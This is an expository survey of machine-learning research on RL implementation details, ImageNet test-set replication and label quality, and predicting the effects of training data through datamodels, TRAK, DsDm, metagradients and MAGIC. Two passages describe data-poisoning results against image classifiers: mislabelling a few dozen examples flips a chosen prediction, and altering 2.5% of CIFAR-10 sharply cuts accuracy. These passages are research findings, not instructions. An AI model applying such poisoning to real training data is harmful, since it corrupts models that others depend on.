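On Hopper, the changes raised PPO's score by 17% and TRPO's by 21%, while switching between the two algorithms made little difference. The choice of algorithm mattered more on Humanoid. With the changes, TRPO, the older algorithm, scored 224 points higher than PPO, while the changes raised PPO's own score by 132 points.

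The clipping rule also fails to keep the new policy as close to the old one as its designers intended. At the start of each update the two policies are equal, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step. If that step goes too far, clipping removes the gradient but does not pull the policy back. On Humanoid, the largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that PPO performs indistinguishably with and without clipping. That fits the results on Hopper and Humanoid, where the confidence intervals overlap, but on Walker2d the full version scored 425 points more. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of clipping, because the researchers tuned the code-level settings separately for the version without it. The broader point about implementation has held up better. The same survey reports that Andrychowicz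 and colleagues trained 250,000 agents in a 2021 study and traced most of the variation to observation normalization, initial weights and the learning-rate schedule, all of which are on the list of nine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still cites the 2020 paper for the lesson that the implementation is part of the algorithm.

### A replicated test set

In computer vision, ImageNet was the usual measure of progress. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error rate in the annual ImageNet contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, when the organizers retired the classification track. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's top five guesses.

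In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested whether such gains carry over to new pictures. They followed the original procedure to build a second test set, ImageNet-v2, and found that models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it. Years of tuning may have fitted the models to the old test pictures, or the new pictures may have been harder. To rule out a difference in difficulty, Recht's team matched the two sets on selection frequency, the share of annotators who accept a picture's label. They measured it with about ten annotators per picture.

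An invented example shows why this matching goes wrong. Suppose 90% of annotators would accept the label of a clear picture and 60% would accept that of a doubtful one. With ten annotators, a clear picture gets exactly nine votes 39% of the time and a doubtful one 4% of the time. ImageNet's creators had already filtered their pictures, so suppose 900 out of 1,000 are clear. About 349 clear pictures and 4 doubtful ones then get nine votes. The new candidates come unfiltered from the photo site Flickr, so suppose only 100 out of 1,000 are clear. About 39 clear pictures and 36 doubtful ones then get nine votes. The nine-vote pictures in the two groups seem equally easy, but only fresh votes can reveal that their true acceptance rate is 90% in the old group and 75% in the new one.

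For *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues collected new votes from 40 annotators per picture. These annotators accepted 85.2% of the labels in the original set and 80.7% in ImageNet-v2, whereas Recht's team had measured 71% and 73%. Stricter screening of annotators probably explains why both rates rose, but not why the original set now had the higher rate. There is also evidence of bias in the older votes, since building the replica with five annotators per picture instead of ten widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points.

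The researchers then estimated how well models would do on ImageNet-v2 if its pictures had the same true selection frequencies as the originals. When they used the new votes directly, the average gap fell from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Forty votes are still a noisy measure, so they also used a statistical model to correct for the noise, which reduced the gap to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. The remainder could reflect overfitting to the old test set, real differences between the pictures, or noise that the correction misses, such as votes from annotators who accept nearly everything.

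The correction also weakened an argument against overfitting. Recht's team had found that each point gained on ImageNet came with a gain of 1.13 points on the new set, which is hard to explain if models were overfitted to the old one. The corrected gain is 1.01 ± 0.09 points, which no longer clearly exceeds one.

### What ImageNet labels measure

Even a perfect replica would inherit the weaknesses of ImageNet's labels. ImageNet's creators searched the web for each class name and asked annotators whether a picture contained that class, without showing them the alternatives. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues let people choose among several plausible labels for 10,000 of the test pictures.

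More than a fifth of the pictures contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes. Models were about ten points less accurate on these, but the difference almost vanished when the researchers counted the label of any object in the picture as correct. In nearly a third of these pictures, most annotators thought the main object was not the one the label named. Models still gave the official label more often than they would by picking one of the objects at random. Pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, often show a soldier whose uniform is more prominent than the helmet. A model can score well on these by learning that uniforms often appear in "pickelhaube" pictures, but that association is of little use outside ImageNet.

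When annotators judged labels one at a time, as in the original procedure, they accepted some other label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the pictures. Some classes, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle", hardly differ. For several of the most confusing pairs, no model distinguished the two classes much better than chance. The annotators were not experts, and ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, so their disagreement with a label does not prove it wrong.

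The same annotators accepted the best models' predictions almost as often as the official labels, so ordinary annotators can no longer tell whether a further gain in accuracy is real. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the test pictures independently and found that recent models had improved substantially less on the new labels than on the old ones.

### Backgrounds and controlled test images

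A model can also give the right label for an unintended reason, such as by relying on the background. Unlike non-robust features, backgrounds are visible to people, who also use them. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues measured how much classifiers depend on backgrounds. They grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, cut out the objects, and pasted them onto other backgrounds.

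Models trained on backgrounds alone classified 40% to 50% of pictures correctly, where guessing would give 11%. To see whether ordinary models use this information, the researchers compared their accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class and from a random class. Both sets have the same rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the difference isolates the effect of a misleading background. A ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes had an accuracy of 96.3% on the original pictures, 89.9% with backgrounds from the same class and 75.6% with backgrounds from a random class. Across the models tested, the gap between the two edited sets was 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes and 6 to 14 points after training on all of ImageNet. The researchers could not explain why full ImageNet training helped so much.

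In the paper's worst-case test, 87.5% of the objects had at least one background in the collection that made the model give the background's class. This assumes an attacker who can try every background, which is far more effective than picking one at random. Single backgrounds also caused many errors, and the most effective insect background made a model label 52% of non-insect objects "insect".

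Training on images with randomly swapped backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points but lowered it somewhat on the originals. Adversarial training against pixel changes did not help. More accurate ImageNet models were better at classifying images from the background alone, but they tended to lose less accuracy when the background was misleading. Pasting cut-out objects onto neutral backgrounds is still a standard control, as in *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026).

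*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) renders 3D models of objects, so a user can change the pose, zoom, surface texture and surroundings, separately or together, whereas cutting and pasting changes only the background. The user can then search for settings that cause errors. When the researchers gave everyday objects the skin of animals such as zebras and crocodiles, a ResNet-18's accuracy on pictures it had classified correctly fell by 90–95%.

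In *Dataset Interfaces* (2023), Vendrow, Jain and colleagues taught the image generator Stable Diffusion a new "word" for each ImageNet class, using that class's training images. A classifier correctly labeled 2% of the images generated from the ordinary prompt for a plate in the grass and 75% of those generated with the learned word, compared with 90% for plates in general. Most of the errors with the ordinary prompt were due not to the grass but to the generator drawing empty plates, while plates in ImageNet usually hold food.

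### Datamodels

All of these tests vary the picture given to a fixed model, but in *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) varied the training set instead. They wanted to predict what a classifier would output on a fixed picture x if it were trained on only some of the available examples. Training a new model gives the answer for one subset, but a training set of 50,000 examples has 2^50,000 possible subsets. A datamodel is a simple function that takes the list of examples used and predicts the output without training a new model.

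To build one, the researchers drew a random subset of the training set, for instance half of it, and trained a network on it from scratch. They recorded the network's margin on x, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. A positive margin means a correct answer. After many repetitions with new subsets, they had a table of subsets and margins, to which they fitted a linear function:

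$$\theta=\arg\min_{w}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(w^{\top}\mathbf 1_{S_i}-f(x;S_i)\Big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

Here m is the number of trained networks, f(x; Sᵢ) is the margin after training on subset Sᵢ, and **1** is a list with a 1 for each example in the subset and a 0 for each one left out. The fitted θ holds one weight per training example, plus a constant omitted here. The last term penalizes large weights and sets many of them to zero, on the assumption that most training examples have little to do with any one picture. Fitting θ to 300,000 trained networks without the penalty gave worse predictions than fitting it to 10,000 with the penalty.

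An invented training set has four examples with weights 0.8, 0.3, −0.5 and 0.1. Training on all four gives a predicted margin of 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.7, so the picture should be classified correctly. Without the first example, the predicted margin is −0.1, so the picture should be misclassified. Removing only the third example would raise the predicted margin to 1.2, because its weight is negative.

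#### Four million networks

The same trained networks can be used for every picture, since each can be run on the whole test set. But estimating the weights reliably takes a very large number of networks. For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data and another 2.85 million on subsets of other sizes. They trained 825,000 more on Functional Map of the World, a collection of satellite pictures, for a total of about four million.

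FFCV, a data-loading library from the same group, made this practical. *FFCV* (Leclerc, Ilyas and colleagues, 2023) showed that GPUs often sit idle during training while they wait for images. On a machine with eight A100 GPUs, a standard program took 75 seconds to read ImageNet once, but about 1,200 seconds when it also decoded, cropped and flipped the images. With perfect loading, training could have run up to 30 times faster. FFCV stores the dataset in one file arranged for reading in large blocks, fetches images before the GPU is ready for them, and compiles the processing steps to machine code. It can also train several networks side by side from one copy of the data in memory, which suits datamodels.

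With FFCV, one GPU trained a small CIFAR-10 network on half the data to about 90% accuracy in 17 seconds. An eight-GPU machine could train 40,000 such networks a day, so it would need about a week to train the 300,000 networks for half-size subsets.

#### How well the predictions hold

Predicted and actual margins had a correlation above 0.99 on random subsets that the researchers had not used for fitting. They averaged the actual margin over 100 networks per subset, because two networks trained on the same data differ by chance. The correlation also pools many pictures, so some of it must come from easy pictures, which have high margins whatever the subset. Plots for single pictures still showed a clear linear relationship.

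Removing chosen examples is a harder test, because the remaining training set doesn't resemble a random half of the data. The researchers removed groups of 10 to 1,280 examples, selected in several ways, and retrained. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on the satellite images. It's surprising that a plain sum of weights predicts these changes so well, given how complicated neural network training is.

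#### Which examples a prediction depends on

Ilyas and colleagues used datamodels to look for the smallest group of training examples whose removal would make newly trained networks misclassify each of 300 random CIFAR-10 test pictures. For about half of the pictures, removing 250 examples or fewer (at most 0.5% of the training set) was enough, though the paper's introduction puts the number below 200. For a fifth of the pictures, fewer than 40 were enough. Retraining confirmed the misclassification in over 90% of cases. These numbers are upper limits, since a smaller group may exist. The best of several alternative methods, which included influence functions, had to remove over 600 examples to get the same result for a fifth of the pictures.

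Mislabelling the chosen training examples is more effective than removing them. For half of the test pictures, 35 mislabelled examples were enough to change the model's prediction. Anyone who can tamper with a tiny part of the training data could therefore control the model's answer on a particular picture, if they knew which examples to change.

The training pictures with the largest weights usually look like the test picture, and some look almost identical. The researchers showed annotators each CIFAR-10 test picture next to its ten highest-weighted training pictures. For roughly 10% of the test set, most annotators said at least one training picture came from the same scene. Published CIFAR-10 accuracies therefore partly measure how well models recognize scenes they have already seen. The satellite pictures each have geographic coordinates, so the researchers could check for matches without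 annotators. Datamodels found more of the test pictures taken close to a training picture than a common method that compares a network's internal activations did.

Duplicates also show why subset size matters. Suppose a test picture has five near-copies in the training set, any one of which is enough for a correct answer. Each copy then makes a difference only if the other four are missing. In a random half of the data this happens about 6% of the time, so each copy gets a small weight and may look unimportant. In a random tenth it happens about 66% of the time. Datamodels fitted to small subsets did sometimes find groups of near-duplicates that those fitted to halves had missed. An example's weight therefore depends on the subset size, and an example with a low weight may still be relevant.

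The full list of weights can also describe a picture. Two pictures with similar lists depend on the same training examples, and grouping CIFAR-10 pictures by their lists produced clusters with a shared pose or colouring. Removing the training examples behind such a pattern changed accuracy on the matching pictures, which is evidence that the networks use the pattern.

Datamodels explain a classifier with a list of training pictures, which a person can look at even if the classifier relies on non-robust features and the pattern linking the pictures is invisible. But the list does not show what the network learned from those pictures, and it describes the average result of a training procedure, not the one network that a developer has deployed. The larger obstacle is the computation needed to train many networks. Training each one in seventeen seconds is possible only for small networks and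 small pictures. The group's next method, TRAK, estimates similar weights from far fewer trained models.

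## Predicting and choosing the effects of training data, 2023–2026

Datamodels were built from hundreds of thousands of training runs. Later methods avoid this by training one model or a few, then using gradients to estimate how a model's output would change if its training data were different.

### Influence functions and TRAK

Give each training example i a weight wᵢ that multiplies its loss during training. A weight of 1 is ordinary training and a weight of 0 removes the example. Let f(w) be some output of the trained model, such as its loss on one test picture. The influence function is the gradient of f with respect to the weights, taken at the point **1** where every weight is 1. It gives a first-order estimate for any other weighting:

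$$\hat f(w)=f(\mathbf 1)+\nabla f(\mathbf 1)^{\top}(w-\mathbf 1)$$

Subtracting the influences of a group of examples from f(**1**) predicts the result of training without them. For example, suppose "training" means averaging n numbers. The influence of x on the average m is then (x − m)/n. The average of 2, 4 and 9 is 5, so the estimate for removing the 9 is 5 − 4/3, or about 3.67, while the true answer is 3. With 100 numbers, the estimated change from removing one would be only 1% too small. The estimate is good for small changes to the data and gets worse for larger ones.

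If the training loss is convex, meaning that it is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, the influence of a training example d on a test example q depends on a simple expression:

$$\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(d)$$

The two gradients show whether d and q push the parameters in similar directions, and H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains each parameter. This calculation cannot be applied directly to neural networks, because their loss is not convex and H has a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. Methods such as EK-FAC therefore approximate H.

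Engstrom's lab colleagues Sung Min Park, Kristian Georgiev, Andrew Ilyas, Guillaume Leclerc and Aleksander Mądry published TRAK in 2023. Engstrom was not an author but used it in later papers. Near its final parameters, a trained network's output changes roughly in proportion to small parameter changes, so TRAK approximates the network with a linear model whose inputs are gradients. Each gradient is as long as the list of parameters, so TRAK shrinks it with a random projection that roughly preserves inner products between gradients. It then computes influences in this small linear model, repeats the procedure for several trained networks and averages the results. Ilyas, Georgiev, Engstrom and Park taught the field's methods in "Data Attribution at Scale", a tutorial at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning.

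The usual test of such methods is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers draw random subsets w⁽¹⁾, …, w⁽ᵐ⁾ of the training set, retrain on each, and compare the actual outputs with the predicted ones:

$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big[\hat f(w^{(j)})\big]_{j=1}^{m},\;\big[f(w^{(j)})\big]_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

Here ρ is the Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. So a method can get a high LDS even if its predictions are far too large or too small. The subsets are also random, so the score is weak evidence of how well a method predicts the effect of removing a deliberately chosen group.

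TRAK's scores are low by this measure. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) measured an LDS of at most 0.21 on ImageNet. They attribute the low scores partly to the estimates and partly to random differences between training runs, which no method can predict from the data.

### Choosing text for language models

Even a weak signal about single examples can be useful when added up over millions of them. Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DSDM*, used TRAK to choose training text. Developers commonly filter web text by its resemblance to a source they consider good, such as Wikipedia. DsDm, short for dataset selection with datamodels, ignores resemblance and ranks each text by its estimated effect on the model's loss on a set of target tasks. With n target examples, and θⱼᵢ as the datamodel weight of text i for target example j, the chosen set of k texts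 is

$$\hat S=\underset{|S|=k}{\arg\min}\;\sum_{i\in S}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\theta_{ji}\Big)$$

Because the datamodels are linear, this comes down to taking the k texts with the lowest average weight.

The candidates were about 217 million 1,024-token slices of C4, a cleaned-up crawl of the web (a token is a word or part of one). The researchers estimated the weights with four 125-million-parameter language models, then trained new models of that size on the selected text. They compared DsDm with random choice and with two similarity filters, including the kind used for GPT-3. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and on a set of algorithm problems, the filters did not reliably beat random choice. DsDm improved performance on all four target tasks, and its small models matched a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on random text with ten times the compute.

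The selected text often looked poor. For SQuAD, it included a garbled sofa advertisement and a dictionary entry that became repetitive. A person would probably have kept some of the lowest-ranked texts because they contained questions and answers, but models trained on the lowest-ranked texts did worse than models trained on randomly chosen texts.

Developers usually want a model that also does well on tasks they have not listed, so the researchers selected text for three varied tasks together and tested 1.3-billion-parameter models on 15 other benchmarks. Models trained on the selected text averaged 38.3% accuracy, compared with 36.3% for random text and 35.2% and 35.6% for the two filters. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on random text with twice the compute also averaged 38.3%. The filters still did not beat random selection when given DsDm's target tasks, so the choice of targets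 does not explain the difference.

The gain was uneven across benchmarks. Accuracy on questions about news articles rose from 7.5% to 15.6%, while accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, fell from 44.9% to 42.3%. Most of the improvement came on benchmarks resembling the targets, so "twice the compute" applies to this mixture of tests, not to language ability in general. Near-duplicates are also a problem here, because the linear rule assigns the tenth copy the same value as the first.

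DsDm relied on small models to choose data for a model ten times larger. Khaddaj and colleagues tested whether small models are reliable enough for this by training models of several sizes on ten datasets, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and books. They measured how well a small model's losses predict those of a 760-million-parameter model across the ten. For a 57-million-parameter model, trained with 175 times less compute, the share of variance explained (R²) was 0.99 on C4 and HellaSwag, 0.97 on two other test sets and 0.89 on a fifth, but only 0.65 on SQuAD. Even smaller models, trained with 370 times less compute, were unreliable on SQuAD and on the trivia test TriviaQA.

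Even on tests where the small models did no better than guessing, their losses shifted with the training data in the same way as the large model's. For image classifiers, Khaddaj and colleagues found that computing TRAK estimates with networks 1,000 times smaller lowered the ImageNet LDS only from 0.21 to 0.19. The language-model experiments used ten very different datasets, and results may carry over less well from small to large models when the datasets are similar. The largest language model tested was also small by current standards.

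### Differentiating through training

TRAK approximates the influence function because computing it exactly requires a gradient through the entire training run. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) found a way to compute such gradients for models with billions of parameters. These gradients, called metagradients, are taken of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training, such as the weight of each training example or the learning rate at each step.

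Training is a chain of T updates, sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, z), where the state sₜ holds the parameters and whatever else the optimizer keeps track of. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{t+1}}\cdot\frac{\partial h_t(s_t,z)}{\partial z},\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_t}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{t+1}}\cdot\frac{\partial h_t(s_t,z)}{\partial s_t}.$$

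The second equation works backwards from the final state, so it requires every state in reverse order. Saving them all takes too much storage. The new algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few and recreates the others by rerunning parts of training. This works only if the data order and all random choices are fixed, so that a rerun gives exactly the same states.

For a run of 1,000 steps, REPLAY first trains normally and saves the state at the start of each block of 100 steps. It reruns the last block, saving every tenth state, and then reruns the last ten steps, saving every state. It differentiates backwards through those ten steps, deletes their states and moves to the previous ten. It holds about 30 states at a time instead of 1,000, and performs about four times as many training steps as a single run, not counting the differentiation.

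#### Metasmooth training

Even an exact metagradient can be useless. With standard training code, many metagradients were infinite, and the rest poorly predicted the effect of a small but finite change. A slight change to the data can send training down a different path, so the output varies jaggedly with the change, and its slope at one point does not predict its value a short distance away.

The researchers measured this by training three times, once with the original setup, once with the setup moved a small step in a random direction, and once with it moved two steps in that direction. If most parameters move the same way in both steps, the training is metasmooth. The score runs from −1 to 1 and gives more weight to parameters that move further. They then tried various modifications and kept those that raised the score. For a small CIFAR-10 network, helpful changes included widening the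 network, normalizing values before the nonlinear step instead of after it, and scaling down the final outputs. The smoothest versions lost little accuracy, and metagradients improved them far more effectively.

#### Better and worse training data

With usable metagradients, a developer can improve a dataset step by step. The developer trains a model on the current selection, computes the metagradient for every candidate example, adds a copy of some that would lower the loss on the target tasks, drops a copy of some that would raise it, and repeats. On the small version of DataComp, a contest in choosing image–caption pairs for a fixed training program, this method, called metagradient descent, improved on random data by about twice as much as the previous leader did.

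The gains in fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a Google language model, to follow instructions were smaller. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 41.2% with all the data, 41.8% with LESS, an earlier gradient-based selection method, and 42.5% with metagradient descent. On the reasoning test BBH, the figures were 35.2%, 35.2% and 36.7%. Metagradient descent showed signs of overfitting, as expected when adjusting 270,679 counts to fit a handful of target examples. Engstrom and colleagues also used it to find a learning-rate schedule in 50 steps that matched the result of a search over more than 1,000 schedules, but they advise against using it for settings that people have already tuned well.

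The researchers also used these gradients to attack models through their training data. Altering 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures lowered the accuracy of newly trained models from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack under the same rules lowered it only to 91%. The attack reduced accuracy across the whole test set, whereas the datamodel experiments had shown that a few bad examples can change the answer on one chosen picture. A real attacker could not make the victim use metasmooth training, so the researchers also tried the altered pictures on an ordinary training program, where accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. They designed the attack with knowledge of the victim's training procedure and tested it on only one small kind of network.

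### Exact influence for one model

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) applies REPLAY to data attribution. When z is the list of example weights, the metagradient is the influence function, so there is no need to approximate the Hessian H.

They also changed the question. Because of the chance differences between training runs, the expected error of any prediction has two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat f(w)-f(w))^2\big]=\big(\hat f(w)-\mathbb E[f(w)]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\,[f(w)]$$

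A better attribution method can reduce its own error, but not the error caused by randomness in training. Datamodels and TRAK leave that second error in place and predict the average over many training runs. Single-model attribution removes it by fixing the starting weights, the data order and every other random choice. It then predicts how a particular model would have turned out with different data, which is often what a developer investigating a deployed model wants to know.

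With a random 1% of CIFAR-10 removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B fine-tuned on instructions, it scored 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. Its predicted losses were also close to the true losses in size, which a high LDS does not require. Its predictions became less accurate as the removed share grew towards 20%, as expected of a first-order estimate.

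MAGIC's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Each output to be explained requires its own backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, this takes 15 minutes on an A100 GPU. TRAK and EK-FAC take much longer for a single image but can reuse most of that work for others. Covering all 10,000 test images with MAGIC would take about 2,500 GPU-hours. The CIFAR-10 datamodels took about 1,400 GPU-hours for the same images, though they used a different network and predicted averages.

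MAGIC also requires metasmooth training, and finding a metasmooth version of a training program can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training normally for a few hundred steps and applying attribution only to the steps that follow, which leaves the effect of the earliest data unexplained.

### Direct tests of MAGIC

Three later papers ran MAGIC and compared its predictions with the results of retraining. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, June 2026) introduced the first open-source implementation, written mostly at the research group EleutherAI. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, September 2026) is a follow-up with Ilyas among its authors. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, November 2026) reported the hardest test, on language models trained from scratch.

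| Date | Model and training | LDS of MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | GPT-2, fine-tuned | 0.98 |
| September 2026 | CIFAR-10 network, 1% of data removed | 0.91 |
| September 2026 | CIFAR-10 network, 5% removed | 0.78 |
| September 2026 | 92-million-parameter language model, fine-tuned, 1% or 5% removed | above 0.99 |
| November 2026 | 86-million-parameter language model, from scratch, full run | 0.17 and 0.22 |
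| November 2026 | The same size of model, short windows with large batches | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| November 2026 | 152-million-parameter language model, four 100-step windows | 0.86 to 0.99 |

The June result is the clearest confirmation because it comes from outside MIT and tests competing methods in the same setting. SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and differentiates through them approximately (a form of "unrolling"), scored 0.39. Two influence-function methods, EK-FAC and TrackStar, scored 0.26 and 0.18. The comparison included no method based on Shapley values, which divide credit according to each example's average contribution across all possible subsets of the data. Quirke and colleagues point out that computing these values exactly would take 2ⁿ retraining runs for n examples.

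They also tried a targeted removal. After fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on text that included biology, they dropped the 10% of tokens that MAGIC rated most influential for a biosecurity test and retrained. The loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after dropping random tokens. This shows that MAGIC found text that affected the loss, but not that it predicted the size of the effect.

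Chen and colleagues sought to reduce the computation needed for many queries. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass can measure any weighted combination of queries as easily as a single one. Their method, SPELL, picks informative combinations and reconstructs the separate influences from them. For 500 CIFAR-10 queries, SPELL reached an LDS of 0.34 with 50 passes, against 0.22 for using one pass for each of 50 individual queries. With 100 passes it reached 0.45. Full MAGIC scored 0.91 with 500 passes, so using a tenth as many passes lowered the score by more than half.

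Lee and colleagues found a more basic limit in models that learned arithmetic from a mixture of web text and synthetic problems. In the 86-million-parameter model, the gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% at each step of the backward pass. Over 30,518 steps, that multiplies it by more than 10⁵⁰, beyond the range of ordinary 32-bit numbers, and 44.7% of the scores were not finite. Capping the gradient during the backward pass made all the scores finite but not accurate. Each of the two full-run results rests on only 12 retrained models, so the figures are rough, but 12 would have been enough to detect scores as accurate as those from fine-tuning.

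Short windows worked because the gradient had less time to grow and the model had less time to diverge. With the amount of data fixed, using smaller batches to stretch a window to 400 steps lowered the LDS to −0.08. The failure is consistent with the theory behind MAGIC, which assumes metasmooth training, but it shows that this assumption can be hard to meet in a long run from scratch. One attempt to stabilize the run, by increasing the optimizer's damping, stopped the model from learning the arithmetic at all.

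Rankings of individual pieces of text also failed to carry over when Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimizer; the correlation between the old and new rankings was at most 0.09. Single-model attribution does not guarantee stable rankings, and finding which texts help in general would require averaging over many runs. Results for broad types of data were more consistent. Worked examples were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful pieces in every setup. With all worked examples removed, the larger model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random removal.

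### Tests of other methods, and a different question

Several results from the same period found weaknesses in the methods that need less computation. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025) studied the case in which only the finished model is available. They compared influence-function estimates with the results of further training and found the estimates stable but surprisingly poor. MAGIC cannot be used in this case because it needs the whole training run.

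In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) posed the same questions with different answer formats. Gradients for different tasks in the same format had a corrected cosine similarity of about 0.4, while those for the same task in different formats had a similarity of about 0. In LESS's published selections for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, examples answered with a letter were 3.7 times as common as in the pool. These results undercut the idea that similar gradients indicate similar skills. They do not apply to MAGIC, which measures an effect on the loss without any assumption about why it occurs.

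TRAK did badly when Yu, Wang and colleagues tested it in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). They fine-tuned a language model on invented facts and checked whether each method could find the documents that stated them. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the question brought TRAK's recall to almost zero, while plain keyword search did well. Much of the failure lay in the methods, since changing the loss and counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens could raise recall by 35 to 72 points. Some decline is still reasonable, because removing one of 50 documents that state a fact should change little. The test did not include MAGIC. The result is relevant to DsDm's estimates, which came from TRAK, but training on the selected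 data confirmed DsDm's gains.

Redundancy also affects whether any single training item is responsible for an output. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) studied this question in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They built each model from parts trained on different portions of the data, so that they could switch off every part trained on a given item and generate the image again. Across 24 such models, trained on 256 to 162,770 images, the largest change that any one removal could cause shrank as the training set grew, whether the item was a single image, all images of one person or all works by one artist. In a black-and-white version of MNIST, 14 of 3,731 generated images did not change by a single pixel, whichever item they removed.

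A smaller check with 1,282 conventionally trained models showed the same trend, so the special design does not seem to be the cause. The result is not evidence against MAGIC, which could correctly predict that removing an item will have almost no effect. But the result limits how much even a perfect method could help an artist seeking credit, though removing many works together could still change the image. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), it is still unknown whether language models behave the same way. In the same piece, James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said that courts would need other ways to judge whether a model had copied a work.
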